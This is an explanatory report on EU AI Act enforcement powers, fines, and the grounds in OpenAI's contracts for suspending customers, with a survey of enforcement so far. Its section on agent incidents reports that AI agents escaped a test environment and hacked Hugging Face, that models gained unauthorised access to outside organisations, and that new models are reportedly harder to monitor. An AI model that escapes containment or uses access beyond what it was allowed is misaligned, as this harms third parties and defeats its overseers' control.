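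When a product poses a serious risk, meaning one that calls for rapid intervention, Article 19 requires the authority to ensure that the product is withdrawn or recalled if nothing else will eliminate the risk, or that its supply is banned. The authority must base its decision on a risk assessment that considers the hazard and how likely it is to occur. It cannot find that a product poses a serious risk merely because a safer competing product exists.

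A foreign provider with no office or assets in the Union may ignore an order. Article 14(4)(k) lets the authority act against an online interface, but only if no other effective means can eliminate a serious risk. Online interfaces include any website or application through which an operator gives users access to its products. The authority must first require the removal of content about the product, or a warning to users. If that fails, it can require online service providers to restrict access to the interface.

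The drafters were probably thinking of web shops. Blocking a shop's page prevents new sales of a kettle but doesn't remove the kettles people already own. With a hosted hiring tool, employers also use the product through the website, so blocking the site would have much the same effect as a recall. Blocking a website would do little about a model that people have already downloaded.

### What an authority can use in December 2026

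Articles 79 to 83 already apply, but an authority can only find a breach of rules that also apply. According to Recital 157, which Springlex prints beside Article 82, the risk procedure is meant to cover high-risk systems that present a risk, prohibited systems, and systems that break the transparency rules and present a risk. On 5 December 2026, high-risk systems do not yet have to meet the requirements written for them, so the procedure can be used only for breaches of the prohibitions and the transparency rules.

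An image generator is the clearest example. Since 2 December 2026, a provider may not market a system whose purpose is to produce intimate images of real people without their consent. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the new Article 5(1a) also bans a system if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, producing them requires no significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. An authority that finds a breach could order correction or withdrawal before the end of the month, and the short 30-day objection period would apply to any national measure that followed.

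Providers of systems that generate synthetic content must also mark their output. Providers whose systems were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. A system that leaves its output unmarked does not automatically fall under Article 79, because the authority needs reason to consider that it presents a risk. A generator of fake news broadcasts might meet that test.

The authority has little power over the hiring tool for now. If it learned of the career-gap fault on 5 December 2026, it could plausibly open an evaluation, since discrimination threatens fundamental rights. It could not find a breach of the data or logging requirements, because those do not apply until December 2027. Unless the tool also broke a prohibition or a transparency rule, the authority could not order the provider to correct anything under the AI Act. It also could not rely on Articles 80, 82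 or 83, because they all depend on the high-risk classification, which is also delayed.

An authority may also be able to act against physical dangers under Article 16(1) of the European Union's 2019 regulation, which requires action if a product is liable to compromise users' health or safety, even if it conforms to the law. An authority could try this against a chatbot that gives dangerous dosage advice, for example. The provider could reasonably argue that the regulation gives way to more specific rules with the same objective, and that Articles 79 and 82 are such rules. The text doesn't settle the point. Even if the authority prevailed, Article 16(1) would not cover the hiring tool.

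### Systems under the AI Office

Under Article 75(1) as amended, the AI Office alone enforces the Act for a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both. If the model supplier bought the hiring tool's provider and the two companies continued to develop the model and the tool, supervision of the tool would move from a national authority to the AI Office. The Office has authority over a system's provider, but over deployers only if they belong to the provider's group.

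artificialintelligenceact.eu's text makes four exceptions to this rule. National authorities keep AI systems related to products under Annex I, systems for critical infrastructure, and systems for the administration of justice. They also keep certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. Recital 31 of the European Union's Omnibus adds that systems used by EU institutions remain under the European Data Protection Supervisor.

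The AI Office also has exclusive competence over AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine, which is a service the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act because of its size. This applies no matter who developed the model. If a professional network with that status added a CV-ranking feature, the AI Office would supervise the feature even if the network used another developer's model.

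Under Article 75a, the Office can require the same corrective actions as a national authority, which are listed in Article 16(3) of Regulation 2019/1020. It can open a formal investigation if it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach of the Act, even if it doesn't suspect a risk to anyone. It can demand information or inspect premises even before opening one. It can also order a company to give it access to a system, explain how the system works, and keep relevant data. If it finds a breach, it can recover the full cost of its work from the company.

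Under Article 75b, a company under investigation may offer commitments, and the Office can make them binding and close the case without finding a breach. The owner of a hiring tool, for example, could keep it on the market by committing to remove a career-consistency score and publish test results every quarter, if the Office accepted those terms. The Office can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments, the facts change materially, or the company's information was incomplete or misleading.

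Before it establishes a breach, the Office must send the company its preliminary findings and explain the measures it is considering. In its decision, the Office then orders the company to comply within a "reasonable period", and Article 75c sets no express limit of 15 working days. The Office must notify the relevant national authority before it withdraws a system from that country's market.

It is less clear how quickly the Office could order a recall. Recital 33 of the European Union's Omnibus says that the Office may use the measures in Article 16(3) but may not use a general power to avoid the conditions on a more specific one. Article 75c sets specific conditions for finding a breach, so a recall based on a breach probably has to follow that article's procedure. The Office would have a better argument for moving faster if the system endangered users' health or safety.

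### Fines and daily penalties

An order to recall a hosted system depends on someone at the company switching it off, and the main way to make a reluctant company do so is to threaten it with financial penalties. For companies supervised by the AI Office, Article 75c allows periodic penalties until they comply with a corrective action, a binding commitment or a decision on non-compliance. These penalties can also be used to make a company answer questions or submit to an inspection.

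The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu caps the charge for each day of delay at 5% of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" of the previous financial year. This is poorly worded and could be read to let the Office charge 5% of a company's annual turnover every day, which would add up to a full year's turnover in 20 days. That can hardly be proportionate, as Article 75c requires, so the better reading is 5% of average daily income or turnover. On that reading, a company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion, or €10 million a day on average, could owe up to €500,000 for each day of delay.

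The Office can also impose ordinary fines. Sorena, a compliance vendor, gives the ceilings in Article 99 as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3% for breaches of the listed duties of operators, and €7.5 million or 1% for false or incomplete information. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure is the limit, so a tool provider with a turnover of €20 million would risk at most €600,000 for breaching one of those duties. The Omnibus extends this lower limit to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices.

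For the company with €3.65 billion in turnover, the maximum ordinary fine is €109.5 million. Daily penalties at the ceiling would take 219 days to reach that amount. The fine may therefore cost the company more than several months of daily penalties, but the company pays it once and can then treat it as a sunk cost. Daily penalties give it a continuing reason to comply quickly.

Article 79 does not give national authorities the power to impose daily penalties. Member states set penalty rules within the limits of Article 99, and the amended text allows warnings and non-monetary measures as well as fines. National law therefore determines whether a national authority can penalise a company by the day.

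### General-purpose models

The Commission enforces the Act for general-purpose models. The Act's references to the AI Office legally mean the Commission, according to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75*. Its main power is in the European Commission's *Article 93*, which lets it request three types of measure from a provider "where necessary and appropriate".

- Under point (a), it can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain duties such as keeping technical documentation and appointing a representative in the Union.
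- Under point (b), it can request measures to mitigate a risk, but only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level".
- Under point (c), it can request that the provider restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it. No further condition appears.

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must consult the Board, which represents the member states, before carrying out the evaluation in point (b). It can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, or to check compliance if the provider's documents are not enough. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access to the model through an API or to its source code. Before requesting access, it may talk with the provider about the company's tests and safeguards.

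As the provision is worded, the Commission has to show less to request the withdrawal of a model than to request a new safeguard for it. This seems backwards, since withdrawal is far more burdensome for the provider and its customers. One explanation is that point (c) also has to work for models without systemic risk. If a provider persistently refused to produce the documentation that Article 53 requires, the Commission might want its model off the market, and a condition about systemic risk would make no sense in that case.

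Speed is another possible reason. Suppose researchers show that a widely used model gives workable instructions for sabotaging water plants. Consulting the Board, gaining access and testing the model could take weeks. Under point (c), the Commission could ask the provider to restrict access at once.

But withdrawal must be "necessary", which is hard to argue if a filter would block the sabotage instructions. The provider would also rely on proportionality, the general principle of EU law that an authority may not impose a heavier burden than its aim requires. The Commission would then need evidence that milder measures had failed or would fail, and the obvious way to get it is an evaluation under Article 92. The most plausible reading is that point (c) lets the Commission order withdrawal without completing an evaluation first, but still requires it to justify the order. In an emergency the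 justification could be quite short. Permanently withdrawing a major model would probably require at least as much evidence as point (b) does.

If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers during a structured dialogue to mitigate the risk, the Commission may also make the offer binding and end the matter. The AI Office can do much the same for systems.

### A request with a fine behind it

Providers can be fined for ignoring a "request" under Article 93, so the word is misleading. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine if a provider intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a requested measure. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that lawmakers wanted fines to cover such a failure, and that the Court of Justice can review the Commission's decisions. Elsewhere in the Act, a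 request can be optional. When the AI Office sends a "simple request" for information under Article 75a, it must tell the company that there is no obligation to answer. Article 93 contains no such statement.

A provider that refuses a request to withdraw its model therefore risks a fine, unless it persuades the Commission or the Court that the request was unjustified. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings to the provider and hear its response. In setting the amount, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made, including under a code of practice.

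The Commission has no express power under these articles to go further than a fine. When an operator ignores an order under Article 79, the national authority must itself prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall the system. Article 93 has no corresponding step for models. Article 101 also doesn't clearly allow daily penalties. It mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in the sentence on setting amounts but doesn't give the Commission a power to impose one, in contrast with the detailed list in Article 75c. A very rich provider could in theory keep its model on the market, pay a fine of up to 3% of its turnover and wait to see whether the Commission fined it again.

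The Commission would have more leverage over the provider's own products. If the provider also sells a chatbot built on the model, the AI Office will usually have exclusive competence over that chatbot as an AI system and can enforce orders about it with daily penalties. However, the chatbot itself would have to be in breach, since refusing to withdraw the model is not in itself a fault in the chatbot.

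### From suspicion to serious risk

The table ranks the tests by how much an authority must establish before it can act. The order is partly a matter of judgement, because some tests concern the strength of the evidence and others the size of the danger. The test for withdrawing a model is ranked by its wording, and would move down the table if the Court of Justice interpreted "necessary" strictly. "Yes" in the last column means that the provision can have practical effect on that date. For AI systems, "Yes" refers to the prohibitions and transparency rules.

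| Test, from lowest to highest | Provision | What it allows | Usable on 5 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to suspect a breach | Article 75a(2) | The AI Office opens a formal investigation | Yes |
| Sufficient reason to consider that a system presents a risk | Article 79(2) | A national authority must evaluate the system | Yes |
| Sufficient reason to consider that a provider wrongly classed a system as non-high-risk | Article 80(1) | A national authority must evaluate the classification | No, from 2 December 2027 |
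| Necessary and appropriate | Article 93(1)(c) | The Commission requests restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Yes |
| Serious and substantiated concern of systemic risk, after an evaluation | Article 93(1)(b) | The Commission requests mitigation | Yes |
| Finding of a formal defect that then persists | Article 83 | Restriction, prohibition, withdrawal or recall | No, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
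| Finding that a system breaches the Act | Articles 79(2) and 75c | An order to correct the breach, including by withdrawal or recall | Yes |
| Finding that a compliant high-risk system still presents a risk | Article 82 | An order to remove the risk | No, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Serious risk that no other effective means can eliminate | Regulation 2019/1020, Articles 14(4)(k) and 19 | Withdrawal or recall; restriction of access to an online interface | Yes, though its reach beyond the AI Act's current rules is uncertain |

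## On what grounds can an AI company cut off a customer?

On 5 December 2026, an authority cannot yet use the AI Act to make the hiring tool's provider correct the tool's bias against career breaks. But the company that supplies the tool's language model may be able to cut the provider off if their contract gives it grounds to do so. If that supplier is OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, a tool provider in the European Union would contract with OpenAI's Irish subsidiary under the OpenAI Services Agreement, which covers the API and other services for businesses and developers.

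OpenAI issued version 050125 of this agreement in May 2025. It took effect at the end of that month, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement*, a post on the company's developer forum. A new version replaced it on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that records changes to online terms. The changes look small. The new version names ChatGPT for Clinicians among its products, and customers outside Europe now contract with a differently named OpenAI company. ConductAtlas's machine-written summary of the new version lists the same three grounds for suspension as the May 2025 version. The summary is poor evidence of exact wording, but the agreement that OpenAI offers the US government, approved in April 2026, also keeps the most important definition unchanged.

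### Suspending a business customer

Section 8.2 of OpenAI's May 2025 agreement lets the company limit or suspend a customer's access if the law requires it, if the customer violates the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or if a suspension is necessary to prevent or end a "Security Emergency".

Even a minor violation that endangers no one can be grounds for suspension. Section 3.1 forbids people to share a login, so if two engineers at the tool provider share a password, OpenAI has grounds to suspend the whole account. OpenAI would be foolish to treat a paying customer like that, but the wording allows it. Section 3 also forbids customers to break the law, violate other people's rights, bypass safety measures, trade API keys or, with narrow exceptions, use the model's output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's.

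If the hiring tool discriminates unlawfully, it could fall under several of these restrictions, including those on breaking the law and violating people's rights. An employer's misuse may also count against the tool provider, because the provider must not "permit" users of its application to break the rules, and section 3.2 makes it responsible for what they do. If one of the forty employers uses the tool to filter out pregnant applicants, OpenAI could suspend the tool provider, and the other thirty-nine would lose the tool too. The provider could reply that it never permitted the misuse, but that argument weakens once it knows the misuse is happening.

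A Security Emergency, in OpenAI's definition, is use of the services by a customer or its users that "could reasonably result in" any of the following:

- a security risk;
- a credible risk of harm;
- infringement of third-party rights;
- liability to OpenAI, the services or a third party.

The definition doesn't require urgency or a threat to computers, although the name suggests hacking. The hiring tool would probably qualify, because rejected applicants could sue the employers for discrimination.

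The agreement also requires that an emergency suspension be necessary and that OpenAI make reasonable efforts to tailor it narrowly to the emergency. If the tool provider can switch off its score for "career consistency" within the hour, OpenAI would struggle to justify suspending the entire account. Section 8.2 does not impose these limits on a suspension for a violation, so OpenAI has good reason to rely on the violation when both grounds are available.

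The definition also covers only what customers and their users do. If OpenAI discovered that one of its models gave dangerous answers about medicines, a tool provider using that model to summarise CVs would not have caused a Security Emergency. To withdraw the model from that provider, OpenAI would have to use a different clause, which lets it change the service.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement made suspension easier and termination harder than under the *Business Terms* of November 2023, which it replaced. The 2023 terms set a higher threshold for policy violations, which had to be "repeated or material". But they allowed OpenAI to terminate the contract, as well as suspend access, for such violations, a legal requirement or a credible risk of harm.

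### Ending the contract

Under section 11.2 of OpenAI's agreement, either party may terminate if the other commits a material breach and fails to cure it within thirty days of written notice. Either may also terminate if the other goes out of business or enters insolvency proceedings. The agreement does not define "material" or explain what counts as a cure. Sharing a password is very unlikely to be a material breach, but deliberately bypassing a safety filter might well be. A tool provider can end a continuing fault by fixing its software, but if it has already trained a competing model on OpenAI's output, the parties could disagree about whether deleting that model cures the breach.

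OpenAI can suspend the account under section 8.2 during those thirty days. The section sets no maximum length for a suspension, and it requires OpenAI to make reasonable efforts to restore access once it "verifies" that the customer has resolved the problem. A customer that denies there was a problem could therefore remain suspended for months while the contract is in force, and it would still owe any minimum spending it had committed to.

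OpenAI can cut off a customer more easily over an unpaid bill. Section 6.2 allows it to suspend or terminate the services when fees are past due, without a cure period and whether or not the breach is material.

OpenAI has the widest discretion over copyright and similar claims, such as a newspaper publisher suing over the material used to train a model. If OpenAI reasonably believes that a third party is likely to bring such a claim against its services, section 13.3 requires it to obtain the right for its customers to continue using them, or to replace or modify the service. It may terminate the agreement "in its sole discretion" only if neither option is commercially practicable, and it must refund prepaid amounts for unused services. It may then terminate the whole agreement even if the customer has done nothing wrong and the claim concerns only part of the service.

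Many software contracts also let the supplier terminate for convenience, meaning on notice and without a reason. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement contains no such clause. Its power over a business customer with a fixed term is therefore not really discretionary, because OpenAI needs one of the grounds above to end the contract before the term ends.

That protection ends with the term. OpenAI can decline to renew by giving notice in time, and section 1.2 does not require it to give a reason. A tool provider that signs for one year can therefore be fairly sure of access for only that year.

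Customers who pay as they go may have less security. The agreement leaves the length of the contract to an order form, which can be a web page. A commenter on the forum post *New OpenAI Services Agreement* called this the big change in the 2025 text and noted that the agreement does not seem to distinguish the API from the business versions of ChatGPT. If the order page states no term, it is unclear how long OpenAI must keep supplying the service. Courts often allow either party to end a contract of indefinite length on reasonable notice, which would give OpenAI something close to a right to terminate without cause.

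### Other contracts from the same company

The grounds also depend on the customer. In the agreement for the US government, section 8.2 allows OpenAI to suspend access only if the law requires it or to deal with a Security Emergency, and only for as long as is reasonably necessary. Policy violations are not listed as a ground, but an attached addendum sends any suspension for a violation through the government's disputes process, which suggests that such a suspension is still possible. Termination by OpenAI goes through the same process, and the company must keep performing while a dispute is pending. According to the addendum, OpenAI's standard terms are partly inconsistent with procurement law, so a large private customer might not be able to negotiate the same deal.

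Individuals who use ChatGPT have a different contract. Outside Europe, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) allow it to suspend or terminate access, or delete an account, if "we determine" that any of these conditions holds:

- the user breached the terms or the usage policies;
- the company must act to comply with the law;
- the use could cause risk or harm to anyone.

The last condition is looser than a Security Emergency because the risk does not have to be credible. OpenAI may also close a free account after a year without activity.

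OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which apply to people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, contain almost the same grounds, but the company must be "acting reasonably and objectively" when it determines that one applies. The extra words are probably there because an unfair term does not bind the consumer under EU consumer law. They would let a court examine whether OpenAI had adequate evidence, and not only whether it had reached a conclusion.

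Both consumer contracts also forbid using output about a person for decisions that have a legal or material impact on them, and list employment as an example. A manager who pastes CVs into a personal ChatGPT account and asks for a ranking is in breach, even if the ranking is fair. OpenAI can close the account on this ground regardless of the AI Act's high-risk rules or when they start to apply.

OpenAI has much more discretion over some of its smaller products. A GPT, for example, is a version of ChatGPT that a user has customised and can share. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) allow it to remove any GPT "at any time for any reason without notice". A recruiter who builds a CV-sorting GPT and shares it with clients could lose it without breaking a rule, though she would keep her account.

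| OpenAI contract | Grounds for suspending access | Who judges, and by what standard | Termination without cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business terms, November 2023 | Legal requirement; security risk or credible risk of harm or liability; repeated or material policy violations; late payment | OpenAI acts, but the ground must exist | No general right, but subscriptions can lapse |
| Services Agreement, May 2025 | Legal requirement; any violation; Security Emergency; late payment | OpenAI acts, but the ground must exist | No general right, but the term can lapse |
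| US government agreement, April 2026 | Legal requirement; Security Emergency | OpenAI acts; its terminations are subject to the disputes process | No general right |
| Consumer terms outside Europe, January 2026 | Breach; legal requirement; possible risk or harm; failed payment | OpenAI, if it "determines" that a main ground exists | Only for inactive free accounts, or if it discontinues the services |
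| Consumer terms for Europe | The same | OpenAI, "acting reasonably and objectively" | Only for inactive free accounts; no promise to offer the services forever |
| Shared GPTs, November 2026 | Any reason | OpenAI, with no stated standard | Yes, though only for the GPT |

### Rules the supplier can rewrite

The Services Agreement allows OpenAI to suspend a customer for violating policies that OpenAI itself writes. Each new prohibition in its usage policy, the list of what customers may not do with its models, therefore adds a ground for suspension. Section 16.13 allows OpenAI to change the agreement or the policies by posting a new version on its website. If OpenAI decides "in its sole judgment" that a change materially affects a customer's rights or obligations, it must normally give at least thirty days' notice. Other changes take effect when OpenAI posts them, and a customer accepts them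 by continuing to use the service.

Suppose the tool provider signs a one-year order form on 1 February 2027, and in May OpenAI bans tools that rank job applicants. Section 16.13 protects signed order forms from later policy changes, except those needed to comply with the law, so the tool provider can keep offering its tool until its contract comes up for renewal. A competitor that bought the same service through an automated ordering page lacks this protection and might have to close its product in June.

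The competitor could argue, though, that the old policy binds it until renewal. The agreement defines "OpenAI Policies" as the version in effect on the latest of three dates, which are the dates of the agreement, the most recent order form and the most recent renewal. The definition does not distinguish between a signed form and a web page. But under section 16.13, the competitor's continued use counts as acceptance of the new policy. A customer in this position cannot safely rely on either reading.

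A customer can protect itself by negotiating the order form. Under section 16.2, the order form prevails over everything else in the contract, and the usage policy ranks last. If the order form expressly permits the ranking of job applicants, a later ban in the usage policy would not override that permission.

The service-specific terms take precedence over the main agreement, and OpenAI can change them by itself too. In principle, it could use them to add a ground that section 8.2 lacks, at least for customers without a signed order form. It has already reserved extra powers there for some products. When a customer installs OpenAI software on its own computers, the licence ends on written notice, and the terms require no reason for the notice. Under the *Service Credit Terms*, OpenAI can immediately suspend or terminate an account if there is evidence that someone tried to sell prepaid credits.

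Similarly, customers may offer the service only in countries on OpenAI's list of supported territories, which OpenAI may update. If OpenAI removes a country, a customer offering the service there could be in violation without having changed anything.

Such revisions are routine. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, restructured its usage policy effective 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory*. Open Terms Archive's *GenAI EU* collection has tracked changes to 56 sets of terms from 12 generative AI services since November 2025, and it checks the terms twice a day.

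Kevin Klyman (2024) compared the policies of 30 developers in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* and counted 127 distinct restrictions. The number and type of restrictions varied widely between developers, so one supplier may allow a hiring tool that another prohibits. He also found that developers alone decide what use is acceptable and rarely disclose how they enforce their rules, so even a customer who has read a prohibition will usually have little idea how often the supplier enforces it.

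In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue that many of these restrictions may be unenforceable under American law. A licence normally rests on something the licensor owns, and copyright largely does not protect model weights or model output. Copyright law may also override claims based on the contract alone. They noted that no developer had yet sued for damages or an injunction over such terms, and that developers had enforced them only by suspending some accounts.

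Their argument weakens a lawsuit more than it weakens a cutoff. A company needs a court to uphold the restriction if it sues a former customer for misusing output, but it can stop answering API requests without a court because it controls the computers, whoever owns the output. If the customer sued over the suspension, OpenAI would defend it by pointing to a violation, and that defence would fail if the rule turned out to be void. The ban on developing competing models is the rule most likely to be found void, because Henderson and Lemley consider restrictions on competition even harder to enforce than those on harmful use.

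### Retiring a model

Section 2.3 of OpenAI's agreement allows the company to update its services periodically, and the definition of "services" does not promise any particular model. OpenAI can therefore retire a model that a customer depends on, even if the customer has not breached the agreement.

If an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI must notify the customer. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to terminate the agreement, but has no right under the clause to keep the old model.

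OpenAI could dispute that retiring a model reduces functionality at all, arguing that the replacement does everything the old model did, and does it better. The loss may still be considerable for the hiring tool's provider, because its bias tests and documentation are based on the old model.

The customer's protection again depends largely on the contract it signed. An order form that names a model and a period would prevail over the general right to update. But section 12.3 allows OpenAI to change anything labelled a beta or preview at any time without notice, so a company that builds a product on a preview model has almost no protection. The addendum for US government customers requires the customer's consent before a material reduction in services takes effect, and OpenAI owes a partial refund if it discontinues something the government has paid for.

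In its consumer terms outside Europe, OpenAI promises advance notice and a refund for prepaid, unused services if it discontinues them. A subscriber whose preferred model is retired would probably get neither under that clause, since ChatGPT itself would still be running.

### What the supplier has to know

Section 8.2 allows OpenAI to suspend access if the customer "violates" the agreement. It sets no standard of proof, such as "if OpenAI believes" or "if OpenAI determines", so read literally, it requires an actual violation. If OpenAI suspends the tool provider over misuse that never happened, and no other ground applies, OpenAI is in breach. The consumer terms outside Europe protect OpenAI better against its own mistakes because they depend on what it determines.

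A business customer may get little practical benefit from this difference. OpenAI can act on whatever evidence it has, including an automated alert, and the customer has to dispute the facts afterwards while its product is offline. Other clauses limit what the customer can recover.

The Security Emergency ground requires much less, because it covers what could happen. If OpenAI also received the thirty complaints that could prompt an authority's evaluation, they would not prove that the hiring tool discriminates, but they would make it hard to deny that using it could reasonably expose the employers to liability. OpenAI could then suspend access the same day, without testing the tool first, provided that nothing milder would work.

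OpenAI would not have to act either. Section 8.2 permits it to suspend and section 11.2 permits it to terminate, but neither creates a duty like the one in Article 20 of the AI Act. OpenAI may use customers' content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse, but the agreement does not require it to look for violations. It could read the complaints, decide that the tool provider is too valuable a customer to lose, and leave the account open without breaching the contract.

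OpenAI loses little legally by waiting to act. Under section 16.6, overlooking one breach does not stop it from acting on the next, so a customer cannot assume that a practice is safe because OpenAI has tolerated it for a year. The rejected applicants cannot use the contract to make OpenAI act, because section 16.10 denies third parties any rights under it.

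## How has each been used so far?

By 5 December 2026, no order under the AI Act from the European Commission or a national authority to restrict, withdraw or recall an AI system or model had become public. The Commission had only asked companies for information. AI suppliers had used their contractual rights against several well-known customers, in some cases within days. The most prominent cutoff of 2026, however, was never fully carried out.

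### Requests for information

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models started on 2 August 2026. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that shortly before that date, a Commission official said the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

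The Office sent its first formal requests for information before the end of August. Mondaq describes two sets. One dealt with safety and security, including how providers protect their models and monitor their use after release, and whether outsiders evaluate them. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office. They had to supply the summary and explain how they comply with EU copyright law.

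Accounts differ on when the requests went out and how binding they were. Mondaq dates them to 29 August and calls them legally binding. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and says they were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler is a lawyer who represents model providers and followed the process first-hand, so his date is probably more reliable, unless the two sets went out on different days.

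If the August requests relied on Article 91, they were binding in practice, whatever their title. The Commission uses that article to request information about AI models, and a provider that ignores such a request risks a fine. The title is puzzling because a company need not answer a "simple request" about an AI system, but Mondaq describes that rule only for systems.

The copyright set could lead to a finding sooner, because a company has either published a summary of its training data or it hasn't. Safety is harder to judge from documents, and the Office might have to test a model to show that a provider's safeguards were inadequate.

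### The agent incidents

Events in the summer made the safety questions more urgent. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

At a press briefing on 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission about OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that, in extreme cases and where necessary, the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), who takes these remarks from the news agency AFP, notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously spoken of a recall in connection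 with specific incidents. Regnier only restated the power the Commission already had under Article 93. He didn't name a model to be withdrawn or set a deadline.

In October, the AI Office sent more requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited, but not verified, in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

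Unnamed sources told Bloomberg in early December that the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing their replies. This was more than four months after the first disclosure. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society organisations and their co-signatories urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market.

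One obstacle is that the incidents happened during testing, and the AI Act exempts some research activity. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the exemption prevents the AI Office from acting on testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, warned that the current rules do not cover research, testing or development. The Commission disagrees. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that Regnier told AFP the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

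The Commission's case looks stronger if the model involved was already on the EU market, because its provider then had a duty under Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks. But withdrawal would be a strange remedy for a leaky test environment, because a company that stops selling a model can keep testing it there. A request for better containment would address the fault more directly and be easier for the Commission to defend as proportionate.

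### Staff and national authorities

The AI Office is small for this work. In late July, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A few days later, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. By early October it employed around 125 people in all, according to AFP. These figures count different groups, so they don't show how fast the enforcement team grew.

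Not all 125 staff work on enforcement, since the Office also helps write guidance and promote innovation. Benifei told AFP that staffing was nowhere near enough for the risks. A unit of 36 could probably evaluate one or two models thoroughly, but it would have more trouble investigating several large companies at once, especially if each had more engineers on a single model than the unit had staff.

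National authorities have had little to enforce, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet and the ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent had applied for only three days by 5 December.

On the day that ban started, the Commission used the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping "nudification" apps from spreading, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). This may well be the quicker route, because a few large services help people find many small apps whose makers can be hard to trace. But the requests did not order any app off the market, and the Commission's guidelines on the ban were still a draft.

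Authorities may have had an effect without publishing any orders. A company that fixes its system after an informal call, or within the period an authority sets, may leave no public trace, so outsiders cannot count these corrections. The European Commission says its rules have already made providers hand over information, though Regnier declined to give AFP any details.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

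The closest completed European examples come from data protection law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a national authority can limit or ban the processing of personal data. A ban can stop a chatbot from answering users, because it has to process their data to do so. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has used this power against two popular chatbots.

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. Ten days earlier, a fault had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI did not properly tell people how it used their data and had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it for training. It criticised false statements about people in ChatGPT's answers and the lack of an age check.

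OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. In April the Garante listed the changes it wanted before it would lift the order, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, about four weeks after the block began. By then it had expanded its privacy information, given people a way to object to the use of their data for training and added an age declaration.

The Garante was even faster with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. On 28 January 2025, it gave the two companies behind the service 20 days to explain what data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this answer wholly insufficient, and on 30 January it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

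By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, though the website reportedly remained reachable. The order therefore had much less effect than the one against OpenAI, which had customers and commercial plans in Europe and chose to comply. An AI Act authority would face the same difficulty with a foreign provider that denies the Act applies to it.

In both cases, the Garante imposed a temporary limit before finishing its investigation. A national authority acting under Article 79 of the AI Act would normally have to finish its evaluation and give the operator time to comply first, so imposing a limit on the same facts would probably take at least weeks longer. The Italian orders also concerned privacy, so they provide little evidence of how an authority would prove that a model was dangerous.

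### OpenAI and Cursor

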